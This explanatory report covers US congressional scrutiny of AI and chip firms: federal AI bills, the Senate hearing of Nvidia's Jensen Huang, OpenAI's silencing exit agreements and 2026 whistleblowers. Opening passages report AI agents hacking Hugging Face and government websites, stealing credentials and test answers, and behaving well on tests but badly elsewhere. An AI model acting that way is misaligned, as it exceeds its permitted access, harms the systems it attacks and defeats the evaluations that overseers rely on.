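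The broader training pause later in September came after the senators' letters, but also after further incidents. By then AI companies had disclosed that their models had hacked government websites as well as private firms.

Congress may have had more effect on OpenAI's public position. In June, Altman urged lawmakers to reject any requirement that models get federal approval before release. As Hawley's investigation became public in September, the company called for mandatory national rules, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Reuters. The two positions are compatible because a company can accept mandatory tests and still oppose a government veto.

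### Where the bills stand

None of the main federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Associated Press reports that several bills and discussion drafts were circulating, some with bipartisan support, but that lawmakers had not agreed on which core ideas could go into a final law. They also disagreed about whether federal rules should override state rules.

On 29 September Hawley announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and people who use agents to commit crimes. Recklessness usually depends on what someone knew about a risk, so a case like Hugging Face would depend on what OpenAI's leaders understood between May and July, which Hawley's inquiry has not publicly established. Ohm's proposal for strict liability would remove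 the need to prove what they knew. But he proposed it for physical harm and critical infrastructure, which might not cover the theft of test answers from a software platform.

Mandatory incident reporting is one of the leading proposals, and OpenAI says it supports the idea. It would address the concern of Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, that many incidents may never become public. But a company can report only what it has noticed, so a reporting law would also need to require monitoring. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April, and the company did not disclose it until after OpenAI's announcement in July.

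Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models for dangers such as loss of human control. Kokotajlo's evidence suggests that such tests could miss these dangers, since OpenAI's agents had looked acceptable on the company's own tests. Hobbhahn recommended that outside evaluators work inside companies while the companies develop and use their models, instead of examining only a finished product. That would give evaluators a better chance of catching agents that behave well in a test and badly elsewhere.

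Two other proposals would go further. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model and fine the company up to $20 million a day for refusing. The bill was pending in the House in September. Such an order would have come too late in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's staff noticed the activity only about a week after the agents used the stolen credentials. Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules.

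Even if Democrats agree on a bill after they take control in January, they will need Republican votes to get past a filibuster and Trump's signature to make it law. On 7 August Trump accused lawmakers of wanting to regulate the industry "out of business", according to Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*.

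## What did the Senate's questioning of Jensen Huang achieve?

Altman stayed away from Hawley's hearing, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia spent more than three hours before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. It was the most hostile Senate hearing any AI industry leader faced between 2023 and 2026. Much of the industry depends on Nvidia's chips, so the company's choice of customers helps determine who can build frontier AI. US export controls bar Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China without a licence, and senators wanted to know how such chips had reached China anyway.

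Huang had avoided the committee's public questions for a year. In December 2025 he met its Republican members in private, and Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, complained that he wanted to "lobby Republicans in secret rather than explain himself" (Brown, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*). The Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted a letter inviting him to testify on 11 June about export controls and Nvidia's business in China. Huang (2026) replied with an offer to host members of the committee at Nvidia's headquarters instead. Six months later he answered the committee's questions on the same subject. Newspaper reports had by then made it much harder for him to refuse, though the committee had gained no new powers.

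### How Huang lost his job and got it back

On 29 October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that US officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, had bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia's chips, and the newspaper's unnamed sources suspected it of steering some of them to China. The same day, Jensen Huang described Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed as "completely normal".

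The *Financial Times* reported on 7 November that the relationship between the two was romantic. According to a chronology in Business Standard, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, went to Huang's home that night to ask whether the reports were true, and Huang confirmed them. The board opened an investigation the next day, accepted his resignation on 11 November and announced it on 12 November. Three House committee chairs promptly asked Huang and Teter to sit for transcribed interviews.

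The board's chair, Harvey Jones, said on 17 November that the directors did not intend to reinstate Huang. The next day he told employees that the board had accepted the resignation because of Huang's "lack of candour". OpenAI's directors had given much the same reason for dismissing Altman in 2023. Nvidia's directors took about twice as long as OpenAI's to give in.

Nvidia's shares fell nearly 14% on 20 November. More than 200,000 people signed an open letter supporting Huang, and the organisers identified about 10,000 of them as Nvidia employees, according to Observer. President Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to help bring Huang back, *The New York Times* reported. The administration worked to assure the board that the government did not consider Huang a security threat and that he did not face criminal charges. The directors voted unanimously on 22 November to reinstate him.

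In its announcement the next morning, NVIDIA said that its directors were now satisfied with Huang's candour and had received input from "senior levels" of the government, but it did not name the officials. The board took him back while a committee of its independent directors was still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him.

The central allegation, that Alice Huang was a spy, remains contested. China calls it groundless, and Singapore said it had investigated her, but not for espionage. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy. *The Washington Post* reported that a memo by Secretary of State Marco Rubio described a CIA report in stronger terms than the report itself used.

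In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that he had not believed she was a spy, had given her no confidential information and had never received a government briefing about her. No authority has announced a finding that he broke the law. On the day of the Senate hearing, a Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Megaspeed, which the department is investigating, also denies wrongdoing.

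### Two closed interviews in the House

Huang answered questions from House members in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that the phrases he heard most often were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". Teter was questioned on 2 December. Lawmakers said afterwards that Teter had contradicted Huang, and Mast concluded that Nvidia had probably run "controls like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

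Outsiders can't compare the two men's testimony, because they have only the lawmakers' summaries. The clearest discrepancy in those summaries concerns Alice Huang. Teter told the committees that she had asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China. Gregory Meeks, the Foreign Affairs Committee's senior Democrat, said that Jensen Huang had not mentioned this the day before. Reports differ on whether she asked while he was travelling in China with Trump or he merely told Teter about it during that trip.

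The private interviews made the public hearing more useful by giving senators something specific to ask about, though Meeks had worried that a private interview would replace a public hearing. On 3 December Huang confirmed the request and said he had passed it on to colleagues, who decided against it. When Dave McCormick, a Republican and former chief executive, asked whether he had really thought hiring her was viable, Huang replied, "She had some good ideas."

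### What the senators asked

Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, gave each senator six minutes instead of the usual five, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). Scott first asked about smuggling. In November 2025 Huang had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, but under oath he answered, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR described this as his first public acknowledgement of something he had long denied, according to *Jensen Huang gets bipartisan grilling* (thinkbigpicture).

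Huang's concession was narrower than it sounded. He said the leaks happened further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers, and that he had found no proof against Megaspeed. He did not say how many chips had reached China, when, or who had sent them. He also carefully hedged his statement on Nvidia's own conduct, saying he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. To show that this was a lie, prosecutors would have to prove what Huang believed about Nvidia's view of its customers.

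Warren asked whether chips had been going to China when Huang denied it. Huang said Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting them. When she asked whether his earlier statements about Megaspeed were true, he said, "I made statements that were truthful", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He may have sincerely believed those statements, but the committee can't judge from his sincerity how thoroughly Nvidia had investigated.

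The most productive questions were about timing. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat and former state attorney general, pointed out that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, after Megaspeed restricted Nvidia's attempts to investigate how it was using the chips. Jensen Huang had testified that his relationship with Alice Huang lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, so it continued for months after Nvidia stopped selling to her company, as Daily Sabah reports.

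Huang said Teter had made the decision and that he himself learned of it "sometime later", though he couldn't recall when. Either he misled the Senate, or Nvidia's lawyers could bar a multibillion-dollar customer without making sure the chief executive knew. Either way, his "completely normal" remark, made sixteen months after the ban, is hard to defend unless he meant only the earlier sales.

Huang also said he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed sometime in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with lawmakers' accounts of his House interview, in which he apparently claimed to have been unaware of concerns that Megaspeed was evading export controls. He may have been talking about different periods or different concerns. A transcript of the interview could show whether the two statements conflict.

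McCormick also questioned Nvidia's compliance, asking who was behind its rapid growth in Singapore. When Huang said it was harder to know his customers' customers, McCormick asked, "Were you even trying?" Andy Kim, a Democrat, pressed Huang on companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, possibly to users linked to China's military. Huang acknowledged that this was a real problem but said of those users, "obviously they're not my customers". Renting allows a Chinese developer to train a model on chips in Malaysia without anyone smuggling them into China.

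Huang's admission that he had not told the board about his affairs confirmed under oath what Jones had implied two weeks earlier. He also said his lawyers had told him that he did not have to report his contact with Alice Huang on his federal security clearance forms. The government, like the board, depended on Huang to tell it about a possible risk.

### What changed, and what had changed already

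Nvidia had announced most of its reforms before Huang reached the Senate.

| Change | Date in 2026 | What probably prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's board creates a committee on national security and export controls | 17 November | Press reports and the crisis over Huang's resignation |
| Nvidia starts looking for a chief compliance officer | 23 November | The board's need to justify reinstating him |
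| Nvidia adds a head of global intelligence and requires cloud companies outside the US to use its chip-tracking software | 30 November | Press reports and the approaching interviews and hearing |
| Huang acknowledges smuggling | 3 December | The hearing, after months of reports and allegations |
| Senators authorise a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | 3 December | The hearing |

Earlier in the year, senators had asked in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website whether Nvidia's board was meaningfully overseeing export compliance. The board set up its new committee only in November, when Huang had resigned and investors were watching. The senators had identified the weakness early, but their letter evidently didn't give the directors enough reason to act.

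There is stronger evidence that Congress influenced the changes of 30 November. Nvidia announced them the day before Huang's House interview, and his statement mentioned working with Congress. As with OpenAI's rules for teenagers, the approaching testimony probably determined at least the timing.

One of those changes weakened an earlier reform. Nvidia had said its chief compliance officer would report to a board committee, but now said the officer would report to Huang and the full board. Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, said that reporting to both is normal, but that what counts is who can "hire, fire and determine compensation", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*. Nvidia did not answer the newspaper's questions about the decision. The new head of intelligence and the chief security officer also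 report to Huang. The board committee is therefore the main new safeguard that doesn't depend on him. It could still matter, because its three directors oversee the trade compliance staff.

The tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, verifies where a chip is so that export officials can audit it. It covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles as it tightens checks*. But Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept the technology. The requirement will have little effect unless Nvidia stops selling to companies that refuse it.

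The hearing's most concrete result concerned the government rather than Nvidia. The committee approved, without audible dissent, a proposal by Thom Tillis, a Republican, to subpoena Lutnick if he failed to appear on 17 December. Lutnick had already agreed to come, so the vote mainly made it harder for him to back out. Still, Kim had failed to get him onto the witness list for 3 December, and a Republican-led committee was now prepared to compel a member of Trump's cabinet to testify. The Associated Press describes Lutnick's appearance as public and NPR describes it as closed, while Scott told Tillis during the hearing that Lutnick had agreed to an open session.

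Lutnick can answer questions that Huang can't. His department, Commerce, approves Nvidia's exports, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that several agencies had for months supported restricting Megaspeed. Warren alleges that Commerce silenced investigators looking into the company, but nobody has proved this.

Scott also said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related documents (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Such a demand doesn't by itself produce any documents, but it makes it riskier to delete them before the next Congress asks for them.

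### Evidence or spectacle?

Parts of the hearing were clearly for show. John Kennedy, a Republican, asked Huang whether he thought Elvis was still alive. Jim Banks, also a Republican, asked how he felt about a report that China had used Nvidia chips to train the AI on a satellite that later helped Iran attack US troops. Huang replied, "Terrible, sir." Decoding Fox News left some senators out of its edited transcript because they let Huang talk at such length. Huang answered many questions by saying the supply chain was complicated, and a senator with six minutes had little time to establish which parts of it Nvidia could monitor.

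Investors didn't seem to learn much either. Nvidia's shares had jumped by roughly a third in early trading when Huang returned. According to WHDH, they were down less than 0.5% as the hearing ended. Investors may already have expected a difficult hearing, but they evidently didn't think his testimony made his departure or new export limits much more likely.

The case for the hearing is that it showed both strengths and weaknesses in Nvidia's controls. The company cut Megaspeed off within about a month of the Commerce Department's request. But Huang couldn't say when he learned of the ban, he kept up a relationship with an executive of the banned customer, and the board knew nothing about it. Journalists and House members had already uncovered most of this, but Cortez Masto brought it together in public by questioning Huang, the person responsible, under oath.

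Huang's concession on smuggling could have the most practical effect. Warren says that he lobbied successfully in 2025 to keep export restrictions out of the annual defence bill. Now that he has acknowledged that smuggling is real, he will find it harder to argue that Congress is solving an imaginary problem. He now argues instead that no company can stop smuggling alone and that government and industry must work together. That argument could support stricter rules for everyone in the supply chain, or excuse Nvidia for what happens after a sale.

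Two pending bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add controls on chip exports. Both have bipartisan support, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia faces only more scrutiny after CEO Jensen Huang's bruising week* (2026). Scott, who hoped to see export-control measures in this year's defence bill, urged Huang to support them. The questioning strengthened the case for legislation, but neither bill had become law when the hearing took place.

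### How far Trump's support protected Huang

Trump had limited the hearing's force before it began. Huang had already suffered the most serious consequence a chief executive usually faces, and Trump had helped to reverse it. Senators could embarrass Huang but not remove him, and the directors who could remove him had just said they were satisfied.

The Justice Department would also have to bring any charge of lying to Congress. According to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026), Trump said on 23 November that Blanche had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Warren told Huang that he should be prosecuted if his testimony or anything else turned out to be criminal. The next day Trump said he had seen "nothing criminal" in the hearing and nothing that should make Huang leave. Blanche's department may still pursue any evidence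 it finds. It has subpoenaed Nvidia in its smuggling investigations, though a person familiar with them told NPR that the department doesn't regard the company as a target. But an executive in Huang's position has less reason to fear a referral when the president has publicly cleared him. Huang did not respond when reporters asked about a possible pardon.

The administration controls export licences too. Shaoyu Yuan of New York University predicts that the political damage will lead to longer licence reviews or tougher conditions on large deals, which could happen if officials want to show that Nvidia gets no favours. However, Lutnick's department would have to be stricter with a company whose leader the president has just helped to restore.

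Trump's support did less to protect Huang from Republicans in the Senate. Scott, Britt, Banks, McCormick and Ricketts all criticised or challenged him. Senators also asked about his closeness to the president, including Nvidia's $25 million contribution to the White House ballroom and what the administration had told the board. The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026) reports that Huang said Trump had called him twice after he resigned, to ask about his family, and that he did not believe Trump expected anything in return for his help. Mark Warner, a Democrat, got him to identify Vance as the administration's main contact. This partly answered Warren, who had been asking for the officials' names since November, though newspapers had already reported Vance's role.

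The directors could answer the remaining questions, including why they accepted that Huang was candid four days after Jones had told employees he wasn't, and whether they had asked for evidence behind the government's assurances. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, told Huang that he didn't believe "a single word" and called for the committee to subpoena the board. Scott could issue the subpoenas with Warren's agreement, which she seemed ready to give. Warren is in line to chair the committee in January and, under its current rules, could then issue them with Democratic votes alone if Scott hasn't.

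## Can a company use contracts to keep insiders silent?

The senators who questioned Jensen Huang relied on facts that others had already uncovered, and such facts often come from employees. A company can use employees' contracts to discourage them from talking. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing staff choose between criticising the company and keeping pay they had already earned.

### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

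OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of equity that employees earned, or "vested", over time. Under the incorporation documents of the company that handled the equity, former employees lost their vested units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. Staff had tended to assume that vested units already belonged to them.

The exit papers contained a non-disparagement clause. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that it barred people from criticising OpenAI for life, and that even acknowledging the agreement broke it. Someone who had signed therefore couldn't tell a reporter why she was refusing to comment. She could still lose her equity if she broke the agreement later.

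In practice OpenAI gave some people much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to find a lawyer, a representative repeated the deadline. When another asked for two more weeks, the company warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

When one former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign, OpenAI changed its threat. It told him it would exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can turn their equity into cash. He would still own his units but might not be able to sell them for years.

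OpenAI's legal position was doubtful. A company normally offers something new, such as severance pay, in exchange for a promise of silence, but OpenAI offered only what the employee had already earned. IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) also notes that the National Labor Relations Board had severely restricted such clauses in severance agreements in 2023, though not for supervisors.

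### What refusal could cost

Even a clause that a court would probably strike down can keep people quiet. Suppose a researcher left OpenAI in April 2024 with vested units worth $1.7 million, the figure Daniel Kokotajlo gave *The New York Times* for his own. Her lawyer thinks there is an 80% chance that a court would protect the units. If she refused to sign an agreement with such a clause, her expected loss would be 20% of $1.7 million, or $340,000, before legal fees, while signing would cost her no money.

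She stood to lose more than that, because her units could grow in value. Investors valued OpenAI at about $86 billion around the time she left and at $500 billion when employees sold shares in October 2025. If we ignore dilution from newly issued shares, her units would have grown to about $9.9 million, and the expected loss to nearly $2 million.

Few people could easily absorb such a loss. Kokotajlo estimated that his equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. In July 2026, another former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was stressed about what would happen to it.

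### How the terms came out

Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 without signing the agreement. He said publicly that he had given up a large sum by refusing. Because he hadn't signed, he could talk about the agreement, unlike those who had.

Piper's report appeared on 17 May. The next day Altman apologised on X, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

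On 22 May Vox published documents that made these explanations harder to accept. Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

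According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, the documents suggest that Altman did know. They don't prove it, because chief executives sign long legal documents they haven't read closely, and other people signed the letters to departing staff. But Altman had formally approved the power to cancel equity 13 months before he said he was unaware of it. Kwon's explanation is weaker, since his name was on a letter that stated the threat.

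The dispute resurfaced in April 2025, when 12 former employees tried to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In an attached declaration, Todor Markov, who had left OpenAI for its competitor Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his involvement (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* indicates that Markov relied on the documents Altman had signed, so his declaration adds a former colleague's judgement more than new evidence. The judge rejected the brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

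### How OpenAI withdrew them

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. CNBC, which saw the memo, reported that OpenAI would also stop enforcing the non-disparagement terms and remove them from its standard exit papers. The release excluded mutual clauses, which also forbid the company to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described it as covering "a majority" of past employees.

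The memo left open whether OpenAI could still keep critics out of tender offers. Altman's assurance that nobody had lost vested equity did not settle this, since a person can own units but be unable to sell them. In June, OpenAI told staff that current and former employees could take part in share sales on the same terms.

The press almost certainly forced the withdrawal. Kwon said his team had found the provision in about April, but OpenAI released former employees only the day after Vox's second report. No senator had written to the company about the agreements by then. OpenAI might have changed the terms eventually, as Kwon said it was already trying to, but it might not have told the people who had signed them.

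The confidentiality agreements that employees signed when they joined OpenAI still applied after they left. Kokotajlo could call the company reckless, but he couldn't freely disclose the internal evidence that might have persuaded people he was right.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies tried to change that. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously, including all four who were still there. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and the other signatories asked the companies to accept four principles:

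- no agreements that bar criticism over risks, and no punishing such criticism by blocking vested pay
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- a culture that lets staff raise concerns with the same bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

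They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections weren't enough because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

The fourth principle was the most demanding for the companies. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, distinguished trade secrets, which could help a competitor copy a system, from confidential information in general, which includes internal discussions and details of safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. A company could reasonably object that an employee might misjudge how to classify a document, or give up on the internal process too early. The signatories accepted that staff should use an adequate internal process first, once one existed.

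The OpenAI whistleblowers gave few details in public. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in *The New York Times* was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Kokotajlo's complaint later gained support. In a letter to Altman, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) noted that Microsoft had reversed its denial and that OpenAI's safety board had not yet approved the model when it was tested in India.

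### The SEC complaint and the senators' letters

OpenAI whistleblowers also went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets and forbids companies from impeding people who want to report violations to it. In a letter dated 1 July 2024, they told its chair, Gary Gensler, about a formal complaint over OpenAI's agreements. According to Warren and Trahan, the main allegations were that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Staff also allegedly had to keep the agreements themselves confidential and give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

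The consent requirement, if enforced, could have done more damage than the ban on criticism, because employees would have had to alert OpenAI before reporting it. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

The SEC could act even though OpenAI was not a listed company. In 2023 it had fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made staff waive whistleblower rewards. There is no sign that it has penalised OpenAI. The whistleblowers had argued that, despite OpenAI's reforms, enforcement was needed to stop other companies from pressing employees into a "code of silence".

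The whistleblowers also gave their letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican with a long interest in whistleblowing. His office shared it with reporters, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Grassley said OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect", a remark also reported in The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*.

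Three letters to Altman followed within three weeks. On 22 July, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to give up any power to punish critics by excluding them from tender offers (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Grassley (2024) wrote on 1 August, after his staff had twice asked OpenAI for records. He asked how many employees since 2023 had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) described his letter as a sign of growing pressure from both parties.

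Kwon answered Schatz's group on 31 July, two weeks before their deadline. According to Warren and Trahan, he wrote that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees, told them so in May, and followed up with updated documents in July. He also described the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline for raising concerns inside the company that was introduced in March 2024, and said that the employee handbook prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency. For about two months after the hotline opened, staff could still lose their equity under OpenAI's exit papers if they criticised the company to outsiders.

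Warren and Lori Trahan were not satisfied, and on 8 August they asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. They also asked whether the handbook or an employee's contract would prevail if the two conflicted, since a handbook's assurances give little protection to someone whose signed agreement overrides them. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave them, or Grassley, the figures they wanted.

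The letters came too late to cause the withdrawal in May, but they could have influenced the July follow-up, which OpenAI sent in the same month that the SEC complaint became public and senators began asking questions. Grassley later cited AI companies' alleged use of restrictive agreements as a reason for his AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

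### Four insiders before the Senate

On 17 September 2024, the Judiciary subcommittee that had questioned Altman the year before heard from four former insiders. Helen Toner had served on OpenAI's board, and William Saunders had resigned from the company that February. Margaret Mitchell had helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her in 2021, and David Evan Harris had worked on responsible AI at Meta.

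Saunders made the most concrete allegation, saying that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other OpenAI engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing ChatGPT. He also forecast that artificial general intelligence could arrive in as little as three years.

Toner asked for stronger whistleblower protections, transparency requirements and outside audits. Harris argued that Congress couldn't rely on companies to regulate themselves. No one from OpenAI testified, so the senators couldn't test Saunders's account against the company's.

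The day before the hearing, OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee without Altman. The committee had just completed a 90-day review that it began in May, which explains the timing at least as well as the hearing does. A year later, OpenAI also made an announcement about teenagers the day before a hearing.

### Meta enforces its contract

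OpenAI dropped its terms within a week of the first report. Meta went to arbitration, a private alternative to court, to enforce a similar non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy. She had agreed to the clause in her severance agreement when she left in 2017. Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out on 11 March 2025, and the next day an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it and to stop disparaging Meta.

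The order was based on her contract and did not decide whether the book was true. It also did not bind her publisher, which kept selling the book. Meta's action gave the memoir a lot of free publicity, and it became a bestseller while its author was unable to give interviews about it.

On 9 April Wynn-Williams testified before Josh Hawley's subcommittee. She said Meta's executives had undermined American national security to win business in China, and that the company had built censorship tools for the Chinese authorities and briefed Chinese officials on AI. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". It said its past interest in China was public knowledge and that it does not operate its services there today.

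That reply is consistent with much of what she alleged, since a company can build tools for a market it never enters. But Wynn-Williams also connected the company's briefings to Chinese military use of Meta's AI model Llama. Meta first released Llama in 2023, six years after she left, so she had no inside knowledge on that point.

### Why she could still testify

A non-disparagement clause is a private promise, so it gives a witness no grounds to refuse a congressional subpoena. Courts also decline to enforce contracts that would defeat an important public interest, such as Congress's need for information. A company that threatens a witness to keep her from testifying may be committing a crime.

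A witness who testifies by invitation is a little more exposed, because nothing compels her to speak. The company would still have to persuade a judge or arbitrator to punish her for answering senators' questions. If she is worried, the committee can send her a "friendly" subpoena, which she welcomes because it shows she had no choice. The New York City Council's subpoenas to Kokotajlo and Alex Turner in 2026 may have served this purpose.

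This protection covers what the witness tells the committee, but not a television interview the same evening, even if she repeats her testimony word for word. Hawley said that Meta was threatening Wynn-Williams with damages of $50,000 for each disparaging statement. In September 2025 Louise Haigh, a British member of Parliament, told the House of Commons that Meta's action was pushing her towards bankruptcy. Meta replied that Wynn-Williams had entered the agreement voluntarily and had so far not had to pay anything under it.

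Contracts can therefore make it harder for insiders to reach a hearing. Committees often find witnesses through press coverage, and may never hear of an insider who is deterred by a contract from talking to reporters. Wynn-Williams had published a book before the arbitrator acted, but someone with the same contract and no publisher would have had to approach the Senate alone.

### What companies now publish

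An employee can judge these risks better if she can read the company's rules before she needs them. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, lets staff report concerns internally, including anonymously through the Integrity Line, or to government agencies, and it prohibits retaliation. But it doesn't give them the right to share confidential information with the public when internal reports fail, which is the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter. OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed in 2026 of sharing confidential information, not of criticizing the company.

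In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, assessed seven companies for its *AI Safety Index*, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so only after the press exposed its non-disparagement clauses. Alphabet and Meta publish codes of conduct that forbid retaliation, but these cover every kind of misconduct and give little guidance on the risks of AI models.

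Anthropic had made a narrower public commitment. In July 2024 co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. He said that people who had signed them were free to say so and to raise safety concerns. That October Anthropic added to its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise not to use such clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. This meets much of the signatories' first demand, though the company can still dispute what counts as a safety concern.

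In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, began a campaign asking AI companies to publish their whistleblower policies. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year and suggests putting it on a website. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this commitment, and Meta refused to sign. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to give certain staff an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously, but a company can comply without publishing its policy.

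## What happened to the insiders who spoke up in 2026?

Three cases from 2026 give a better idea of how companies treat employees who raise concerns than published policies do, because the policies contain only promises. The insiders disclosed different things to different people, and the consequences for them varied widely.

| Insiders | What they disclosed | To whom | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
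| Two OpenAI employees | Poor monitoring of new models during testing | Executives, and later a newspaper | None reported; they remain anonymous |
| Jacob Coxon | His judgement that AI companies are being reckless | The public, and later the New York City Council | He gave up his job at Anthropic |
| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang | Concerns about AI designs that people can't monitor; OpenAI also alleges they mishandled sensitive information, and they deny leaking any | Colleagues, and in Balesni's case a board member and an outside researcher | OpenAI dismissed them |

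### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report from 29 September 2026, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. They also said staff had raised similar concerns for months, which OpenAI either dismissed or acted on too slowly.

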